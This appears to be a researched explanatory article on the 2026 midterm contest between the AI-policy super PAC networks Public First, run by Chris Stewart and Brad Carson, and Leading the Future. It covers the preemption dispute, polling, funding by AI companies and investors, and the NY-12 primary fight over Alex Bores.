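# Chris Stewart's Public First and its contest with the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future

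## The two networks and what they disagree about

Leading the Future and Public First are rival networks of US political committees that fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and that most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest November races lost. The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who lost a Democratic primary in June.

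Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First together with a Democrat, Brad Carson, and ran its Republican side.

### The legal vehicles

Federal law limits how much anyone may give directly to a candidate, and the usual way around the limit is to give to a super PAC. This is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and spend without limit, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with their campaigns. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), as well as its independent expenditures, which include any advertisements it buys for or against a candidate.

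In June 2026 Stewart's committee spent nearly $880,000 on ads for Representative Celeste Maloy, who faced a Republican primary in Utah. Maloy told Deseret News that her campaign "cannot coordinate with any outside groups". Her opponent, Phil Lyman, thought this was beside the point because a candidate can know who is "buying your steak dinner" without coordinating with anyone.

Each network had a 501(c)(4) nonprofit alongside its super PACs. A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, may do some political work and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It may also give money to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit as the donor but not the people who funded it. Campaign finance watchers call this dark money.

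The policy dispute centres on preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future came first, announced in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed. Its named backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI does not donate to political committees, as Deseret News points out. News reports nonetheless often treat the network as OpenAI's own, and Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, writes that it received millions from the company.

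Two consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that raises money and runs digital campaigns for Republicans, and was digital director for Mitt Romney. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. According to their launch release, carried in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the super PACs would pay for independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, while the 501(c)(4) groups would develop policy, keep scorecards on legislators and answer critics quickly. Work would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and spread to the rest of the country in 2026.

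Leading the Future has a super PAC for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican races, American Mission. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Nathan Leamer leads the network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

The organisers were copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors and Vlasto was its spokesman. Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections and supported friendly candidates in both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). It also opposed candidates it regarded as hostile. The two best-known, both Democrats, were Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who lost a Senate seat in Ohio, and Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California after Fairshake had spent $10 million against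 her (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, 2025).

The method was unusual because the ads didn't mention crypto. They praised or attacked a candidate over whatever voters in that race cared about, such as inflation or healthcare. The blogger danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that this makes sense because the ads are meant to change politicians' incentives, which doesn't require voters to form a view on crypto. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after crossing the industry will learn, without being told, that crossing it is risky.

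It is hard to say how much Fairshake's money affected the results. Brown, for example, was running in a state that Donald Trump carried comfortably on the same day. But the method can work even if the money did not swing the race, as long as other politicians believe it did. A major bill on stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, later became law.

It was unclear whether Fairshake's approach would work for AI. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* contrasted AI with cryptocurrency, which only a small minority of Americans own. Most of the rest had no strong feelings about crypto for Fairshake to overcome, but AI was already angering voters in both parties.

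### Public First

Stewart and Carson announced Public First in November 2025 in direct response to Leading the Future. Carson had been a congressman from Oklahoma, Under Secretary of the Army and president of the University of Tulsa. He is co-founder and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, according to its staff page. The founders initially aimed to raise $50 million, according to launch coverage collected in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*.

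Their network is structured like the one they set out to oppose. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican races and registered as a super PAC on 25 November 2025, according to the spending tracker at Citation Needed. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which works in Democratic races. A third committee, called Public First, may support either party. The nonprofit behind all three is Public First Action, whose best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

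Public First has a separate arm for each party, even though Stewart calls AI regulation "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". The figure rests on surveys in which 80% of voters want the government to put guardrails on AI development even if that slows it down. But elections are partisan, especially primaries. A Republican who wants AI rules has to defend that position to Republican voters while a Republican White House is trying to stop the states from writing such rules. An endorsement from a former Republican congressman presumably helps that candidate more than one from a committee that also elects Democrats. Another reason to work with both parties is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law will almost certainly need bipartisan support whoever holds the majority, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

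Public First did not necessarily have to match its rival's spending to be useful. danieleth argued at the time that political money has diminishing returns, since the first ads that make a candidate known do more than later ones. On this view, a smaller fund could offset some of a larger one's influence. Another argument was that politicians face a difficult choice when big donors are on one side and voters on the other, and that having big donors on both sides makes it easier to side with the voters. In June 2026, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

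### Stewart's route to the issue

Stewart is an Air Force veteran and author who represented Utah in the House for about ten years. He resigned in 2023 to spend more time with his wife, who was ill. Maloy, whom his super PAC later supported, had been his chief legal counsel and won the seat he left. (Stewart says the committee interviewed Maloy about AI legislation like any other candidate before endorsing.)

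Stewart traces his interest in AI to the House Intelligence Committee. He told Deseret News in June 2026 that no one understands better than he does how important it is to beat China in an AI arms race. But the committee also helped approve Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into military intelligence, and Stewart says this work showed him the risks. He said he wants "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". His efforts to protect children predate his work on AI. In January 2023, while still in Congress, he was promoting a bill to keep children under 16 off social media.

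The third is the most specific to AI. Stewart wants models tested before release so that people know what threats they might pose. This demand is consistent with worrying about China, because a model that could help an enemy is a security problem whoever built it. In the June statement that Axios quoted, he listed keeping advanced technology away from "adversaries like China" alongside protecting children and defending American workers.

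Shortly before Public First began, Stewart had taken a post much closer to the Trump administration. On 15 October 2025 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank set up by former Trump officials, named him chair of its new AI and emerging technology team, according to its *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). In his statement that day, he cited the administration's AI Action Plan as inspiration and focused on innovation and the danger of falling behind, though he also spoke of protecting families and workers. About six weeks later, when he launched Public First, he asked for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". The two statements are compatible, but his emphasis had shifted considerably from innovation toward oversight. It is unclear whether Stewart still chairs the institute's team, and the Deseret News profile of June 2026 does not mention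 the post.

### The preemption dispute

Neither network says it opposes regulation. Vlasto told CNBC in July 2026 that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for AI. Carson told the same reporters that once Washington has a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, so these statements alone do little to explain the groups' spending.

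The two networks differ over how strong the rules should be, and over what happens to state laws until Congress passes any. Leading the Future has said its main goal is to elect people who will support federal policy and so prevent a fragmented, state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The dispute is therefore largely about which safeguards count as adequate. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would give Leading the Future its single national framework, but would be a defeat for Public First.

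Past conduct gives some reason to take the difference seriously. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that earlier in 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed it as part of a larger bill, and the Senate removed it. Vlasto now denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws, and cites its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. That support came after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. The network still spent about $8 million against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Vlasto's denial is therefore fair only in the limited sense that Leading the Future will accept a state law if it is mild enough.

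Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same product everywhere, so different rules in each state would raise their costs and slow them down. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them will be the foundation of anything his party does on AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) counters that the feared patchwork bears little resemblance to what states have done, because the laws of the few states that have acted increasingly serve as national standards in practice. Hochul's changes to New York's RAISE Act lend this some support because they brought it closer to California's law, but two states are weak evidence of what the other 48 will do.

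The conservative case against preemption also matters, especially for Stewart's half of the network. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies made that case in American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), when Scalise was trying to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Toscano agreed that both sides ultimately want a federal standard. He wrote that opponents of preemption would give up some state powers in exchange for stronger federal rules, but only after an open debate and once those rules exist. The institute's own poll with YouGov found 43% of Trump supporters against putting preemption in the defence bill and 25% in favour. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from an advocacy group. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a similar provision earlier that year is stronger evidence of opposition.

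Late in 2025, Stewart went on Fox News Radio's *From Washington* and discussed a possible executive order under which the Justice Department could challenge state AI rules. With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. In early 2026, legislators in Stewart's own state, Utah, tried to require developers to disclose the risks of new AI models, but the administration quashed the attempt. Maloy acted as a go-between for the legislators and the White House. Stewart told Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the move to prevent state regulation but encouraged by more recent executive actions, which asked for early federal access to new models for testing.

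Stewart said "the whole purpose" of Public First is to argue for "guidance from the federal government", so his disappointment does not mean he supports state power for its own sake. His position is close to what Vlasto says he wants and to Toscano's bargain, in which the states keep their laws until Washington has a replacement. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties dislike "preempting with nothing". In Utah, the White House had stopped a disclosure rule when there was no federal law to replace it.

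Congress has not settled the matter. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

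## How each side described the other

Public First told voters and politicians that a few rich donors were trying to escape regulation. Leading the Future replied that its opponents would slow American companies down and let China win. Both networks made these claims in press releases, interviews and advertisements, which are good evidence of their strategies because they chose the words and paid to repeat some of them. These materials are much weaker evidence of why the donors gave, and they cannot show whether any voter changed sides.

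### Public First's case

The November 2025 launch release promised to defend the public against "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation", as quoted by Urwin. It also accused "anti-safeguard super PACs" of trying to "kill commonsense guardrails around AI", according to Slashdot. These are much stronger charges than that a rival prefers federal rules to state ones. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Bores summed up the industry's position more bluntly as "No one should regulate this at all". He compared its $100 million to a venture capital investment, since the returns on unregulated AI could run to trillions.

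Stewart's statements were milder. "This isn't a partisan issue", he said at the launch, warning that government had failed to act on other emerging technologies and that "we can't afford to make the same missteps". He didn't name the technologies, but his earlier bill on children and social media suggests that social media was one. In the June 2026 release he again called his concerns "not partisan issues", while Carson attacked "anti-regulatory voices in our democracy", as Axios reported. The difference in tone makes sense if Stewart's job was to reassure Republicans that they could support AI rules without joining the Democrats' fight against billionaires.

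Carson told NOTUS that he would rather have his side's "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment" than Leading the Future's $100 million and 15%. He said his side's money was meant to keep candidates who raised AI policy from fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep".

### The poll behind "80/20"

Stewart's "80/20" figure for public support was a little lower than Carson's. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* reports the remark but doesn't name the surveys behind it. The most likely source is a Gallup poll that NOTUS also cites. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's position in AI, and published it in September 2025, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

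In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a poll that gave a nationally representative sample of US adults two options. The government could "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly, or it could put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Of those polled, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. The rules were the choice of 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

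Stewart is therefore right that the issue is "not particularly partisan", and he overstates the opposition when he puts it at "20". But Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules and reducing them, and Public First wants new ones. The question did not specify which rules or mention the states, so someone who wanted the single national framework that Leading the Future describes could have been among the 80% who chose to maintain rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is Leading the Future's favourite theme.

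Vigers and Lall also report that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. This result helps Stewart more, because testing before release is his most specific request. The survey was a year old when the general election campaign began, but opinion doesn't seem to have moved in the industry's favour. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults surveyed in June 2026, found trust in AI still low and optimism about its economic effects falling.

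A candidate can't tell from any of this how much voters care. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is a lot to spend on persuading Republicans if four in five already agree, so the organisers presumably thought the agreement was shallow, or that conservative politicians had not yet noticed it.

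### Leading the Future's case

Leading the Future says its mission is to oppose policies that hold back innovation, keep AI's benefits from people or let China "gain global AI superiority", along with anyone who supports such policies, according to Michigan Public. Its objection to a patchwork of state laws is partly about cost, but the concern about China also makes it a national security argument. On this view, state rules slow down American developers but not Chinese ones, so each additional set of rules narrows the American lead.

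The argument allows for regulation. Vlasto told Axios that candidates the network supports would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that created jobs, beat China and protected "the safety of kids, users and communities". He told CNBC that the matter was urgent because AI was still in its "early innings" but spreading fast. The position is at least coherent, since a country can want safety rules and also want a single national set of them.

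Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told NOTUS that groups "who want to open the door for China" to dominate AI would put the economy, children and communities at risk of exploitation. Vlasto praised the network's Democratic endorsees for "putting the politics and extremes aside", implying that the other side had not. According to Fortune (2025), the network also intended from the start to counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prizewinning AI researchers who warn about more powerful systems.

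Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, began with a multimillion-dollar campaign of issue ads for federal regulation, announced in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In May 2026 Wired reported that it was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected it to a set of fake social media accounts. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China views and memes that encouraged violence. Build American AI responded that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy", which did not deny a connection. If the Midas Project is right, people working for the industry's side created a fake extremist to argue against.

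The charge about China is also an odd one to make against Stewart's half of Public First. Defending Our Values ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, and supported Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, who wants stronger export controls on semiconductors. Both wanted tougher limits on chips than the Trump administration, which had allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China.

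### How well the descriptions fit

Public First's claim that its rival wants no rules is too strong. Axios noted that three Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed together, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all said AI needs regulating, for reasons including privacy, jobs and the environment. A network opposed to any regulation could surely have found Democrats who had shown less support for it.

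But it is easier to find the network resisting strong rules than promoting them. It spent heavily against Bores over the stricter version of the RAISE Act. It also put $5 million behind Byron Donalds' run for governor of Florida, where the sitting governor, Ron DeSantis, favours rules to protect consumers from AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. In Texas it helped Jessica Steinmann, who promises on her website to cut regulations to secure AI dominance over China.

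Vlasto's promise to protect children is harder to judge. The RAISE Act is about developers' safety plans, so opposing a strict version of it doesn't contradict a wish to keep children safe. Critics object to preemption itself. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, joined parents' and child-safety groups in asking members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs. They argued that preemption would ban state laws that protect children and teenagers. That would depend on what a federal law put in their place.

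Leading the Future's picture of its opponents as simply wanting fifty sets of state rules is no more accurate. In February 2026, Public First Action launched its first ad in Tennessee, supporting two bills backed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. One was the Kids Online Safety Act. The other, the TRUMP America AI Act, would write into law the call for a national framework in Trump's order against state AI laws.

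Stewart's super PAC was just as flexible about whom it supported. It backed Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". The super PAC also backed Maloy, who said in a debate on 16 June that she had "worked hard" against White House proposals to stop nearly all state regulation, according to Deseret News (2026). The two women would probably vote differently on a preemption bill, but both speak of pairing AI progress with safeguards, and that was apparently enough to win the super PAC's support. Both networks also spent money to elect Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican.

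The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, the largest publicly named donor to Public First Action, had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would override some state laws. Anthropic said the override wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Safety advocates had already criticised the bill as weak, so the company and the movement it helps to fund sometimes disagree.

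### Ads that left out AI

The Texas Tribune found that most ads in the state from both networks' super PACs did not explicitly mention AI, and that names such as Defending Our Values did not show viewers the connection either. An American Mission ad in Texas presented the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and a Trump supporter with a record of winning fights. Its closest reference to its sponsors' business was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". An ad for Steinmann promised to "promote and advance American innovation", along with support for the police and a lower cost of living.

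The paper connects this silence to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres nearby. That explains Leading the Future's choice better than Public First's, because Public First says the voters are on its side. Public First may have avoided the subject because voters who favour AI safeguards can still choose a candidate based on taxes or immigration, in which case an ad about AI wastes airtime. A super PAC trying to win a primary also has different needs from a nonprofit promoting a bill, as Public First Action was in Tennessee.

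Leading the Future's first ad against Bores made its public argument about AI, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Later ads turned to his time at the data company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was to "elect kindred spirits", people who already agreed with the donors. A super PAC backing such a candidate doesn't also need to persuade voters about AI.

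### The proxy-war reading

Some observers believe neither network and see the contest as a business rivalry. Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, said in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public that the hostility "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". She also writes in her tracker that, according to critics, Anthropic is simply promoting policies that would help its business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic, which favours regulation, with OpenAI and a handful of executives and investors as "Big AI", and counts more than $180 million from them to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms.

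Phil Lyman made a version of this charge in Utah. He said the support from Defending Our Values proved that Maloy was complicit in Anthropic's effort to shape its own regulation, and that she should have mentioned the group when she spoke in favour of AI data centres in a debate. Maloy replied that her campaign was focused on "communicating directly with voters about my conservative record". In response, Stewart told KSL that his group wanted "reasonable guidelines for AI development", the same thing "that most Americans are worried about".

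Data centres were a poor issue for Lyman to choose, because Defending Our Values takes no position on them and he and Maloy largely agreed about them in the debate on 16 June. They disagreed about regulation, and Lyman warned that government intervention could destroy the free market in AI. But Maloy had acted as a go-between on Utah's AI bill before Stewart's group bought its ads in June, so it seems more likely that the money followed her position than that her position followed the money. She could still feel indebted, which was Lyman's point about the steak dinner, and nothing she said rules that out. In another Utah primary the same month, the Democrat Nate Blouin made much the same complaint about billionaires buying a seat. Leading the Future supported his opponent, Ben McAdams.

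OpenAI denies being part of a proxy war. The Tech Oversight Project quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying of Leading the Future, "That's not OpenAI." The group called this a lie, described the super PAC as Lehane's "brainchild", and pointed out that Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, about a third of what the network had raised by then. Lehane did hold talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch, and Brockman has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission. Although the company and the network are legally separate, in practice they are fairly closely connected. But Andreessen Horowitz's founders have given twice as much as the Brockmans, so calling the network OpenAI's leaves out its biggest funders.

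Anthropic's connection to the other side is more open, since the company itself announced its $20 million gift, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent "vast resources". By June 2026 the gift made up about a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised, and a spokesman told CNBC that the money was restricted to educating the public about AI policy. Carson said employees of OpenAI and Google had given too. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, the companies are divided internally as well as from each other.

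## The fight over Alex Bores in Manhattan

The networks' most expensive fight was over New York's 12th Congressional District (NY-12), which runs up the middle of Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. Jerry Nadler, the Democratic incumbent, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). The winner of the June 2026 Democratic primary would therefore almost certainly succeed Nadler. Bores joined the race in October. He had represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly since 2023, after nearly a decade in the technology industry.

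### The RAISE Act

Bores turned to AI legislation in 2024, when AI companies had made voluntary safety promises to the Biden administration and Congress showed little sign of writing them into law. He approached Andrew Gounardes, a state senator who had already passed technology laws over the industry's objections (Scola, 2026, *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*). Their bill addressed catastrophes, which Bores defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

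The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in June 2025. That version required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing serious misuse of their models, such as help with biological weapons, and to disclose serious incidents. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic on the drafts. He removed a requirement for outside safety audits, which he says the industry refused to accept.

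Governor Hochul signed the weakened bill on 19 December. Companies must still report incidents within 72 hours, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Industry allies described the final law as greatly reduced. The following June, Bores still called it "the strongest AI-safety law in the country" in The Nation (*Alex Bores*, 2026). Both descriptions may be right, because so few states have laws of this kind.

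Leading the Future objected to the bill before Hochul changed it. Moffatt and Vlasto said it would "handcuff" American AI, help China win and "leave users exposed to foreign influence and manipulation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*. Most of this is an objection to any state regulation of AI, so it would apply equally to a well-drafted state law. It is hard to see how publishing a safety plan would expose anyone to foreign manipulation. They also called the bill "uninformed", though a legislator with a master's degree in computer science had negotiated it with OpenAI.

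### The first target

On 17 November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto announced that Bores would be their first target. Bores says they named a figure of at least $10 million about three weeks later.

He also says that the founders publicly declared their wish to "make an example" of him. He has repeated that phrase in interviews and in his concession speech, but it is not clear that they ever used it. Vlasto has said something close to it, telling Scola that he wanted the first ad to frame Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem, meaning people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, thinks the real aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Billen is an opponent and can only guess at their motives. But the group announced its plan to oppose Bores seven months before the primary, which it had little reason to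 do if it only wanted to keep him out of Congress.

Bores used the announcement to raise money the same morning, asking for donations from anyone who didn't want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". In the last quarter of 2025 he took in about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of large AI labs. Gifts to a candidate are public, unlike gifts to Public First Action. By June 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI employees, 30 from Google employees and 56 from Anthropic employees.

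### The ads and the legal letter

Bores had expected his opponents to avoid AI, as Fairshake had avoided crypto. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI", he told Scola, "because they're in the wrong." But Think Big's first ad, released in December while Hochul was still considering changes to the RAISE Act, ended with the line "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress". It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned crypto executive. He had been a major funder of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Supporters of the movement had attended a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores co-hosted. Think Big spent only about $120,000 on the ad, so it may have been aimed at the governor and other politicians as much as at voters.

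The second ad, six weeks later, was the kind Bores had predicted. Think Big claimed that while at Palantir he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE raids were leading the news, and ICE agents had shot and killed someone in Minnesota. Vlasto explained the choice of subject to Scola by saying it was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

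Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory", and also sent letters to the television stations. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, Bores said he never worked on the ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he handled. His campaign said software he had helped patent was for reading big banks' loan records. He says he left the company in 2019 because of its work for ICE.

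Vlasto did not withdraw the ad. He accused Bores of "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks" and demanded a full account of his work and pay at Palantir. The known facts support a weaker charge than the ad's. Bores worked for Palantir while it held the ICE contract and stayed for some time after the contract became controversial, but that does not mean he built or sold the agency's software. Some of the five current and former employees interviewed for Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* also thought the ads misrepresented his record.

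The attack was awkward for Leading the Future as well, because one of its founding backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, not to Think Big. By mid-February the group had nonetheless spent about $1 million on a Palantir ad, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). In the plan, Bores asked Congress for federal rules, including independent safety testing of powerful models, which was similar to the audits he had given up in Albany.

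Public First entered the race that month, days after Anthropic announced its gift. It began with $450,000, according to *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*. Its ad came from Carson's half of the network and opened with "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat", a line Stewart's half could hardly have used in a Republican primary.

### Counting the money

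Reports of the spending vary widely because they count different groups. Only Think Big spent heavily on attacking Bores. Its total was about $8 million, somewhat less than the pledge he had described, and much of that came in June. Transformer's tracker showed $4.2 million at the start of the month, and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported $7.6 million by the 17th.

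On the other side, Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure of $19 million, which covers all the AI safety super PACs that backed him. Two of these were outside the Public First network. You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, and Dream NYC was a smaller committee that supported only Bores. The $15 million that Michigan Public reported the day before the vote combined spending for and against him.

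Sledge (2026) later found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which is consistent with $13 million for him and $8 million against him.

Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side, also had a large outside donor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss, first planned to give about $5 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, according to Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026). He ended up giving about $10 million. The retail workers' union RWDSU (2026), which backed Bores, called this "an assault on our democracy". By the end, outside groups had spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores.

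### Dream NYC and the rule against coordination

Dream NYC was the pro-Bores group with the most direct link to Anthropic's staff. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 that Transformer's tracker shows the group had raised by the end of March. By 10 June it had spent $1.67 million on the race, according to its FEC filing.

The ban on coordination doesn't stop a candidate from publishing instructions that a super PAC can read. Bores had such a page on his campaign site, with a message for "especially Seniors, Women over the age of 55 and progressive voters" to see. Lasher began his own page by saying that he had written legislation to stop super PAC spending because he "believes pages like this shouldn’t exist" (Micah Lasher campaign).

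Politico also looked into at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores, and asked Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy whether they were responsible. According to The Verge's report on the AI super PACs in NY-12, the evidence pointed instead to Larsen's group, which declined to comment. None of this is evidence that Dream NYC and the campaign talked privately, and they would have had little need to because the instructions were online.

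### The polls and the result

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). There seems to be no public poll from that time to check this against.

In March, each network gave Transformer a poll that favoured its own side for the article *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action's poll had Bores leading with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's poll had him at 11%, well behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and narrowly behind George Conway, a former Republican known for criticising Trump. A poll from Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11%.

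In May, another Conway poll had Bores narrowly ahead, as did one from a pro-Bores super PAC, according to Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). The change in Conway's polls is probably the best evidence that Bores gained support during the spring, because Conway, a rival, had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling*, an independent poll of 425 likely voters on 16 and 17 May, had Lasher on 22% and Bores on 20%, with 32% undecided. Lasher's lead was well within the margin of error.

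Emerson also found Bores ahead among men and behind among women. Lasher led 32% to 21% in a June AARP poll of likely voters aged 50 and over (PoliticsNY's *NY-12*, 2026). Bores's messaging page singled out older women, who seem to have been the voters he most needed.

Lasher won on 23 June. In the election-night count, he received 40,106 votes (39%) and Bores received 35,822 (35%), according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). Schlossberg was a distant third. The groups supporting Bores had spent $19 million, or about $530 for each vote he received.

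### Why Bores lost

The attack ads could have decided the race. Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, and $8 million of advertising may well have moved that many people. But there is little sign of this in the polls. Bores was two points behind in mid-May and only four points behind on election night, although Think Big spent nearly half its money in June. Supportive ads ran in greater numbers, however, and may have offset the effect of the attack ads.

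His allies argued that the attacks had helped him. Pat Ryan, a New York congressman who endorsed Bores partly because of the AI debate, told Politico that the spending was "10x backfiring". Even Chris Coffey, a strategist supporting Lasher, wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots with him". The attention brought Bores national interviews and the support of Our Revolution, a progressive group that disagreed with him about military funding for Israel but wanted someone in Congress who would challenge the technology industry.

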